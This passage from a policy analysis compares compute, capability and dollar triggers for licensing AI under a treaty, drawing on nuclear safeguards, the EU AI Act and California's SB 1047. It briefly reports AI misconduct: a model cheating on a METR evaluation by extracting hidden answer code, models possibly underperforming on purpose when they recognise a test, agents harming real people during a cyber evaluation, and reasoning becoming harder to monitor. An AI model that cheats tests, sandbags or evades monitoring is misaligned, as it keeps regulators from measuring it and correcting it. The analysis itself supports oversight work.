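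Companies also plan their products around official limits. Several firms, for example, now want to build reactors that run on uranium enriched to below 20%, the current limit, but well above the usual level. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported that a 2024 article in *Science* had found that uranium above about 12% could make practical weapons. The American Nuclear Society strongly opposed lowering the American limit, arguing that research reactors had used such fuel for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. The society may be right about the past record, but its objection also shows how much harder a limit is to move once an industry has invested in products that fall just below it.

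### A list of chips

An AI treaty could copy the trigger list almost directly, listing advanced AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory they need and the machines that make them. A government could then export a listed item only to a buyer whose data centre or factory was open to inspection. The list could stay short because so few companies make these goods, and governments could apply it without estimating how many FLOP anyone had used.

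However, most of the goods would belong on a dual-use list, because AI chips also do ordinary commercial work, whereas a centrifuge for enriching uranium has few other uses. The 2025 change to the heavy water rule, which exempts buyers who don't intend to use it in a reactor, would be hard to copy for AI chips, since a buyer can switch them to a different use within hours.

Iraq's method would also work against a chip list. A developer who could not buy listed chips might build a cluster from older chips, consumer chips, or chips designed to fall just below the list's specifications. NVIDIA sold China chips of this last kind after the American export controls of 2022, and the United States tightened its rules the following year.

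The largest gap is that an export list does not apply to what a country makes and uses at home. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fills this gap by placing all nuclear material in its non-nuclear members under safeguards, wherever it came from. An AI treaty that relied on exports alone would not cover American data centres full of American-designed chips, or Chinese ones full of Chinese chips, which its members would most want to inspect. A list can therefore help decide which facilities must admit inspectors, but not which training runs in those facilities need a licence.

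### A quantity of compute

A treaty could also use a compute figure the way the IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium. Owners would declare all their large clusters and everything they ran on them, and the figure would only set the size at which inspectors must be able to detect an undeclared run. A developer would gain nothing by staying just below it. However, far more developers would have to report, although their reports could be brief.

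*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes a calculation of this type, assuming that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 AI chips for a year and that the world has 2.5 billion chips that could be used for one, a deliberately high number. To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation, inspectors would need to examine 580,000 chips a year if it took 10,000 chips, or 58,000 a year if it took 100,000. The paper estimates that the IAEA examines roughly 140,000 items a year in its full inventories, so the workload would be comparable in scale. But as in Shavit's sampling scheme, a smaller quantity means more inspections, so budgets would soon limit how far a compute figure could be lowered, just as they have kept the plutonium figure from changing.

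That history suggests that a threshold with more legal force would be even harder to lower. Critics of the 8 kg figure could not get it lowered, even though nobody's right to hold plutonium depends on it. A licensing threshold in FLOP would determine who needs permission, so lowering it would meet the same objections about cost and new ones from every developer it newly covered. Negotiators could make later reductions easier by funding enough inspections from the start to enforce a threshold well below the first one they adopt.

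Compute also differs from plutonium in that using it for a forbidden purpose leaves no shortage. Diverting 8 kg of plutonium creates a discrepancy between a plant's books and its stock, but 10,000 chips used for an unlicensed run are all still in their racks when the inspector arrives. The inspector can detect the violation only from a record of what the chips did.

A compute threshold also becomes outdated faster than the significant quantity for plutonium. The physics of a bomb does not change, and by the early 1950s designers knew how to make one with much less than 8 kg of plutonium. If 8 kg is too high today, it was too high by about the same factor in 1977. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, a threshold that was right at first would be eight times too high in under two years.

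## Measured capability as the trigger

A trigger based on what a model can do would not become outdated as models need less compute. If a treaty required a licence for any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it would still cover such models even if a new method cut the compute they need tenfold.

The danger comes from what a system can do, and compute matters to a treaty only as a loose proxy for capability. A capability trigger could cover the record-setting Claude models that fall below a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as well as abilities that a model gains by using more compute after release. It would also exempt a very large training run that produced only a weather forecaster.

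### Scores, task lengths and red lines

One form of capability trigger is a score on a composite index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. Epoch AI built it because single benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. In its basic form, the method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses them all together so that this formula fits the known results as closely as possible:

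expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026. A treaty could require a licence for models rated above, say, 180.

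Another form of trigger uses the length of tasks a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. After METR updated its results in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could handle tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

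A treaty could also use a dangerous capability as its trigger. AI companies already do this in their safety policies. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes these commitments as conditional red lines, under which a company must strengthen its security or safeguards if a model gains a certain ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set such thresholds mainly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) notes that each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can revise the policy. OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a model first, and a treaty with a similar clause would not restrain anyone for long.

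A variant of this trigger is based on the harm a model could cause rather than on its abilities. Anthropic drafted a proposal for Congress under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Despite the exact figures, someone would still have to judge how much harm a model might cause.

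### What the 2026 proposals would trigger

The most developed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (August 2026) define pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified capability level. They wrote for American law but think their four options, with some changes, are also promising for an international agreement.

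| Option | What companies would have to do | How capability comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | The pause covers any gain in capability, including in unreleased models |
| Minimum compute shares | Use at least 70% of compute, for example, to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and outputs of that research | The government adjusts the shares using measurements such as the ECI |
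| Limit on automated research | Keep models above a set capability level out of AI research and development | The suggested rule uses age instead: only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may do this work |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the existential risk they create below a limit, such as 1% a month | Outside assessors judge the risk |

Only the second option uses a capability score directly, and it uses the score to adjust duties that already apply. The example shares leave a company 5% of its compute for everything else, including work on better models. The third option's nine-month rule replaces a test with a date, which an auditor can check far more easily. At the reported doubling rate, the newest permitted model would complete tasks less than a fifth as long as those the newest model overall could complete.

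A risk of 1% a month compounds to about 11% a year. Lifland and colleagues think a well-run risk ceiling would be the best of the four, but they admit that its subjectivity makes it vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. The difficulty would be greater between rival states, because their assessors would have to agree on a probability that nobody can measure.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post from November, proposes a simpler trigger. It asks AI companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the index, and a growing share after that. Reaching 205 would oblige companies to devote compute to safety, but it would not require approval or ban anything.

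The figure of 25% comes from nuclear power plants, where safety often takes at least 20 to 30% of the capital cost. The figure of 205 starts from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which ptd calls arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. It cost between $3 billion and $6 billion at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd compares this with the $700 billion in damage from the Chernobyl disaster and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. On those numbers, an attack as costly as Chernobyl becomes possible at

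169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ 6) ≈ 203 points, or

169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ 3) ≈ 208 points

The doubling is the weak step, and ptd concedes that it is heavily simplified and inaccurate. It is based on an observation that 5 points once matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, but Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise evenly with its index. The starting point is also uncertain, since Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the same model at 166, which would lower the range to between 200 and 205.

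ptd presents the proposal mainly as a precedent and calls 25% obviously too little for AI that advanced. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project puts AI that outperforms top human experts at around 210. Whether such a rule would slow anything also depends on where the safety compute comes from. In an economic model, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found that taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, whereas taking it from capability research delays them.

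In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people. Such limits would need some measure of how far that process has gone. One candidate is the share of AI research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report this share and that outside evaluators monitor it. Evaluators would observe models doing real work, which is an advantage over a test score, but they would need access to a company's most sensitive operations.

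The AI Futures Project has since put more weight on compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every pacing rule, including rules triggered by capability, requires auditors to verify how companies use their compute. Otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027, without waiting for any test result. A capability trigger would thus require verifying capability as well as compute use.

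### Testing before the model is finished

A developer can measure a model's capability only after training at least part of it, which is why MIRI settled for limits on compute.

One response is to forecast a model's capabilities from smaller training runs. Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, so forecasters would have to link the loss to benchmark results and then show that the benchmarks match what the model can do in the world, which MIRI calls notoriously difficult. A rival government would also have little reason to trust such a forecast, because it would rest on the developer's private experiments.

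Tests at checkpoints during training are more promising. Suppose a treaty required a test at 10^25 FLOP and at every doubling after that. An ability might still appear suddenly between two tests, as arithmetic did in the early GPT-3 models, but inspectors would discover it before the training compute had doubled again. They would have to give each checkpoint some post-training before testing it, because a half-trained model may otherwise do badly on tests it could pass.

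Checkpoints do not remove the danger entirely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026), so a partly trained model might already be worth stealing. Inspectors who schedule tests by FLOP must also be able to count FLOP, so checkpoints work only alongside a compute limit.

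### How much a score depends on the tester

Capability scores are also imprecise. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom, a difference of about a year of progress at the later doubling time of 3.6 months. Horizons vary even more by type of task. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen than for software.

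The interval was wide partly because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. It has since added longer ones, but these are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled labour. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A treaty threshold near the frontier would therefore rely on the tests in the range where they are weakest.

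A composite index delays this problem but doesn't solve it. Under the formula above, a perfect score implies infinite capability, so its users have to treat 100% as slightly less. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, described a new way of calculating Epoch AI's index that estimates uncertainty better. Outsiders can find new sensitivities within weeks or months of such a change. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified the adjustment to perfect scores as one.

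A low score may also mean only that testers did not find good prompts, supply tools or allow enough attempts. Testers also have to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. A treaty would need a rule for scoring them, and the choice is not obvious because a model that can break into its own test has shown an ability that matters for security.

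Tests can also overstate ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a treaty is meant to cover AI that can run its own research, a trigger based on easily checked tasks might apply too early.

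### Disputes over the index

States would have good reason to argue about which tests to use. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. If the threshold were 165, only OpenAI's model would need a licence under the general index, and only Anthropic's would need one under the software index. If the two companies were in rival countries, each government would prefer the index that exempted its own company's model.

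They could also question who made Epoch AI's index. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind it, and some of its staff helped write the paper. Epoch AI has full rights over the index, and nothing suggests that the funding distorted it, but a Chinese negotiator would hardly accept that as settled. Companies could not simply report their own scores either. Anthropic runs a modified version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its results are not comparable with the public ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also says that developers' reports on their own models do not replace external verification.

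Epoch AI also recalculates all the index's scores when new results arrive, so an unchanged model could cross a treaty threshold overnight. Negotiators could freeze one version of the index, but it would become outdated faster than the 1995 export list in the nuclear Additional Protocol did. A general index also misses narrow dangers. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field, so a tool such as MegaSyn, which designed thousands of toxic molecules, could stay far below any threshold.

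A licensing trigger would also reward developers for scoring just below the threshold. At present they want high scores, which help sell their models, and Epoch AI runs its own tests to guard against inflated results. Private benchmarks, which Lifland and colleagues recommend, make it harder to train a model to do well on a test, but they help much less against a developer that trains its model to do badly.

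### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might also hold back without any instruction from its developer. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it considered whether the model was deliberately underperforming and decided that this was unlikely, partly because an automated review of the model's written reasoning found little sign of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results. A rival government would discount a developer's answers, so much would depend on the review of the model's reasoning.

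That evidence is getting weaker. Monitors often read a model's reasoning to find out what it intends. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that post, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. If a model may have recognised the test and testers cannot follow its reasoning, a low score is poor grounds for exempting it from a licence.

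### Tests that rivals could accept

A high score on a capability test is much more convincing than a low one. If a model breaks into a secure computer in front of inspectors from both sides, nobody can reasonably deny that it has the ability, whereas a model that fails repeatedly may still have it. Rivals could therefore rely on test results more safely to bring a model under a treaty than to exempt one.

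Joint testing could exploit this difference. Each state would bring its own secret tasks to a jointly examined computer, such as the trusted cluster in Shavit's scheme. The model would need a licence if it passed any state's test and the other states could confirm the result. Each government would then have a reason to test its rival's models thoroughly, so lax testing would be much less of a concern. However, inspectors would learn what a rival's best models could do, including in cyberattack, and governments may refuse to allow that for models with military uses.

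Capability testing can also be interrupted when a dangerous test goes wrong. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its testing. A treaty would need a rule for models left untested during such a pause. If they were exempt, a state could avoid the trigger by delaying the tests.

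Safety margins help with ordinary measurement error. Suppose a treaty is meant to cover models with a time horizon of 40 hours. The upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4.2 times its central estimate, so with similar uncertainty the trigger should be set at

40 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 9.5 hours

At a doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach that level about seven and a half months sooner. That extra caution is acceptable if the trigger requires a licence, but a heavy burden if it imposes a ban. The margin also covers only random error. A bias that affects every measurement, like the one caused by the geology of the Soviet test site, can exceed any margin based on the scatter of the results. A model trained to underperform would bias its test results in this way.

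Rival states should probably start with a compute threshold low enough to cover most models of concern, test those models at checkpoints, and add any smaller model that scores high enough on a joint test. The EU's AI Act already uses a compute threshold as a presumption and lets regulators designate models on other evidence. A model above the compute threshold should need more than a low score to be exempted, such as proof that its developer trained it only on weather data.

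## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption with power to designate

The EU's hybrid trigger binds 27 states, although the AI Act does not license training runs. The Act puts extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting, on providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". A provider is whoever places the model on the European market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties itself. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

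### How a model comes under the rules

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute in much this way, as a first filter.

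Under a presumption, the compute threshold determines who has to produce the evidence. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to show that its model does not belong in the category, and below it, the Commission has to show that a model does. A hybrid trigger can therefore work with a less accurate threshold than a pure compute trigger, because models wrongly included or left out can be reclassified. But each correction takes time and expert staff, and a badly placed threshold makes many corrections necessary.

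Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model is an exception, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, whose independent experts the Commission selects. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

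The criteria for designation are in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (or signs of it, such as cost and energy use) and the types of input and output. It also lists benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so a model can qualify because it is popular. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's science service, gives bias as an example of a risk that grows as more people use the same model. The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission decides how much each one matters.

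Both routes apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets this test but can only do a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is exempt. So is a weather model, however large. The same rule probably excludes MegaSyn, the tool that designed toxic molecules, in which case the Commission could not designate it either. To cover specialised biology or chemistry models, a treaty would need a separate trigger, like the lower figure for biological data in President Biden's executive order.

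### What counts towards the total

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Under them, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Type of compute | Counted | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Training | All compute that directly updates the model's parameters, before or after release | Recalculation done only to save memory |
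| Synthetic data | Generating data that is not public, including samples that the developer discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Other models | Training models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger model whose outputs teach the new one, or a reward model that scores its answers |
| Research | None, unless it contributes directly to the model | Safety tests, failed experiments and research that only teaches the staff something |

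If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. All operations also count equally, whatever the number format.

The exception for larger "teacher" models matters most. In the earlier example, a developer trains a teacher with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses 2 × 10^26 to train a second model on the teacher's answers. Aguirre's accounting rules count at least 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP for the second model, while the Commission's count 2 × 10^26 plus the compute used to generate the answers. Under the Commission's rules, a very capable model can therefore have a low compute count. The Act would cover the teacher too if the developer sold access to it. If the developer kept it in-house, it is less clear whether the Act would apply, because the guidelines cover internal use only when it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights.

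The guidelines are stricter than the MIRI draft on successive training runs, which the draft has no rule for adding up. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider would gain nothing by splitting one long run into a hundred short ones.

Providers may use any method of estimation that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might really have used

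1.3 × 8 × 10^24 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

and crossed the threshold in good faith. The Commission can deal with such a case by asking for the records, whereas rival states would need an agreed margin of error.

### Models that another company modifies

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is about

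3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is over a hundred times what the MIRI draft would allow for the same model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications now use a third of the original model's compute. The rule therefore protects poorly against dangerous changes, since fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take a tiny share of that compute. Three companies could also each add 30% in turn, nearly doubling the total without any of them reaching the threshold. The one-third figure is only "indicative", so the Commission could still act against a smaller modification that significantly changed a model's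 risks, but a treaty body might not have that freedom.

### A model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP contests the presumption

Suppose a company plans a language model with 400 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Companies reserve chips long before a training run of this size, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins. If the company settles its plan on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 March. In its notice, the company reports 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, explains how it got the figure, and argues that its model will not match the most advanced models.

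The company can fairly argue that 2 × 10^25 FLOP is relatively little compute, since the largest known run used 25 times as much and GPT-4 used about the same amount in 2023. But Anthropic set performance records in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the company's model might not be far behind in capability. The Commission therefore wants actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design, data and training methods. It does not accept the argument that the company's safeguards remove the risk, because the duties are meant to reduce that risk.

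Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the company's duties apply while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. If the facts then change substantially, for example because the company decides to add a long stage of reinforcement learning, the company must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties continue and the company can challenge the rejection in the EU's courts.

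Before training, nearly all the evidence consists of the company's own predictions. A regulator can tolerate that when it can demand the finished model later and impose a fine. A rival government without those powers would have little reason to grant the exception.

The test also changes over time, because the Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as relative to the most advanced models of the day. As the frontier advances, more models above 10^25 FLOP will have a good case for exemption, even if they are as dangerous as before. A treaty meant to keep AI from helping with biological weapons should instead name that ability in its test.

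### An efficient model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose another company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens, many of them generated by a larger model that the company never releases. The total is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. The model performs as well as the market leaders, works for hours without supervision and soon has 30,000 business users in the EU.

In principle the Act covers a model with high-impact capabilities regardless of its compute. But the Commission had set no benchmarks for such capabilities when it issued the guidelines, so only the compute rules require a provider to notify the Commission. The Commission has to find a capable model below the compute threshold itself, through published test results, a complaint or an alert from the scientific panel. It can then ask the company for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from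 the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The case for designation under Annex XIII would be strong. The model's benchmark results and autonomy are evidence of its capability, and it has three times as many business users as the Act requires to presume a high impact. The company can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest, and only for reasons that have arisen since. If that fails, it has to wait another six months before asking again.

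The main weakness of designation is that the systemic-risk duties begin only when the Commission informs the company that it has designated the model. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider had to notify the Commission before training. If the company releases a model in January and the Commission designates it in June, the company has no systemic-risk duties for those five months. If it published the parameters, designation cannot recall the copies. A licensing treaty is supposed to act before training, so it could not rely on this kind of designation for its most dangerous cases and would need an earlier warning, such as tests at checkpoints during training.

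The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but there seems to be no well-documented case of it designating a model below the threshold, so little is known about how well the designation power works in practice.

### Changing the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a rule it makes under a power granted by the legislature. Under Article 97, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. A change does not need ratification by national governments, and no single government can block it.

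As Ansari notes, the Act contains no automatic formula for adjusting the compute threshold. It is also unclear whether the threshold should go up or down. Under Recital 111, thresholds should strongly predict both capability and systemic risk, but the threshold may need to be higher to single out the most advanced models and needs to be lower to cover all the dangerous ones.

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts for advice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. It argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. The drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had a similar concern.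 They wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had designed the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and that the threshold might soon stop fitting that purpose.

Erben and colleagues also suggested setting the threshold relative to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that would give 5 × 10^25, half the figure they recommended.

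Their advice looks less safe after Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would have had to designate most of that year's Claude models on other evidence. Erben and colleagues did warn that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened, and pointed to the designation power as the remedy for models that a threshold misses.

For the capability test, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed combining benchmark scores into one number. The scores would be weighted by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best separates the models. The regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that matched it would qualify. They also proposed updates every six months and measures against companies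 that underperform on purpose.

Both studies give their authors' views, not the Commission's. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised a press report on an internal note from February, which listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority than before. In May, the EU adopted a law amending the AI Act, mainly to address implementation problems, according to the version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) updated that October. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The EU can change the threshold within months of deciding to, but it had not done so two years after the Act became law.

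### Who could designate a rival's model

The Commission can already designate an American or Chinese model without Washington's or Beijing's agreement. The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and companies want access to that market. But the Commission has no hold over a model that its developer never offers in Europe, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Rival states would worry most about these two kinds of models.

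A treaty between the United States and China would have no common executive to designate models and probably no court that both would obey. It would still need a way to deal with the efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, for example if the developer is Chinese and the United States wants the model licensed.

The members could vote on which models to designate. If the treaty had 20 members and only three had frontier developers, the other 17 could designate any model without burdening their own industries. That might be good for safety, but either power seems unlikely to join on those terms. Requiring the majority to include both powers would solve this problem by giving each a veto.

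A consensus rule has the same defect, more obviously, since China could refuse. Each power would designate only its own models and those of third countries. The treaty could exclude the developer's state from the decision, but in a two-member council like the one in the MIRI draft, the rival would then decide alone.

An expert panel looks better, provided it can make decisions. The EU's panel only sends alerts. The panel would have to examine the model, so a government would have to give foreign experts access to it. A panel with equal numbers from each side might also split along national lines, and if a neutral chair had the casting vote, the sides would argue over who should be chair. Something similar happened at the World Trade Organization, whose appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

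The panel would be more likely to work if it had less to judge. Annex XIII's open list of criteria works for a trusted regulator, but rivals could each pick the criteria that suited them. Experts would find it harder to be partisan about the narrower question of whether a model passed an agreed test in front of both sides. The treaty should also allow appeals within weeks, because under the EU's six-month wait, a state could use a baseless designation to hold back a competitor until the model was out of date.

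Consensus works much better for exempting models above the compute threshold than for designating models below it. If a state vetoes an exemption, a model whose developer claims it is harmless merely stays under licence, but if a state vetoes a designation, a possibly dangerous model goes unlicensed. Rival states therefore have a reason to set the threshold lower than the EU needs to. Erben and colleagues could recommend 10^26 FLOP partly because the Commission can designate efficient models below it, and a treaty could not count on anyone to do that. With a lower threshold, more models that are harmless would need licences, and a state could refuse reasonable exemptions to burden its rival's developers. The rival could do the same in return, which might keep both fairly reasonable.

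## Dollar triggers in American state laws and their problems abroad

A low compute threshold covers more small developers, and American state legislators have tried to spare them by adding a dollar amount to the trigger. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP, the figure from President Biden's executive order, but neither relies on it alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states with frontier safety statutes by August 2026. California's and New York's are mainly transparency laws and do not license training runs.

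### SB 1047 and the price of a run

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". The developer had to reasonably estimate that cost "using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

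The legislature added the dollar condition by amendment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recall in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that critics of the compute figure most often objected that it would cover far more than frontier models as compute got cheaper. The bill's supporters also used the dollar figure to reassure small companies. On their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, they promised that the vast majority of AI startups would have little or no new duties.

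Because the bill used market prices, a developer that owned its chips got the same result as one that rented them. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run at the compute threshold takes

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

Such a run costs more than $100 million if the price of a chip-hour is above $1.44. At $3, even a run of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP costs $100 million, so every run above 10^26 meets the dollar condition and only the compute figure matters. At $0.72, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 escapes the bill. In general, for a price of p dollars per chip-hour,

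effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 FLOP and (10^8 ÷ p) × 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP

The threshold would therefore have risen automatically once compute became cheap enough. The bill would also have raised the $100 million figure each year in line with California's consumer prices, pushing the threshold up further.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure every year with the approval of a nine-member board, but the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that it could not have changed the dollar figure. This limit would have made it hard to cover efficient models. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to 10^25, a training run of that size would have cost only about $21 million at $3 per chip-hour, so the dollar condition would have exempted it. The agency could have raised the effective threshold without limit, but at that price it could not have lowered it below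 4.8 × 10^25.

### From the run to the company's revenue

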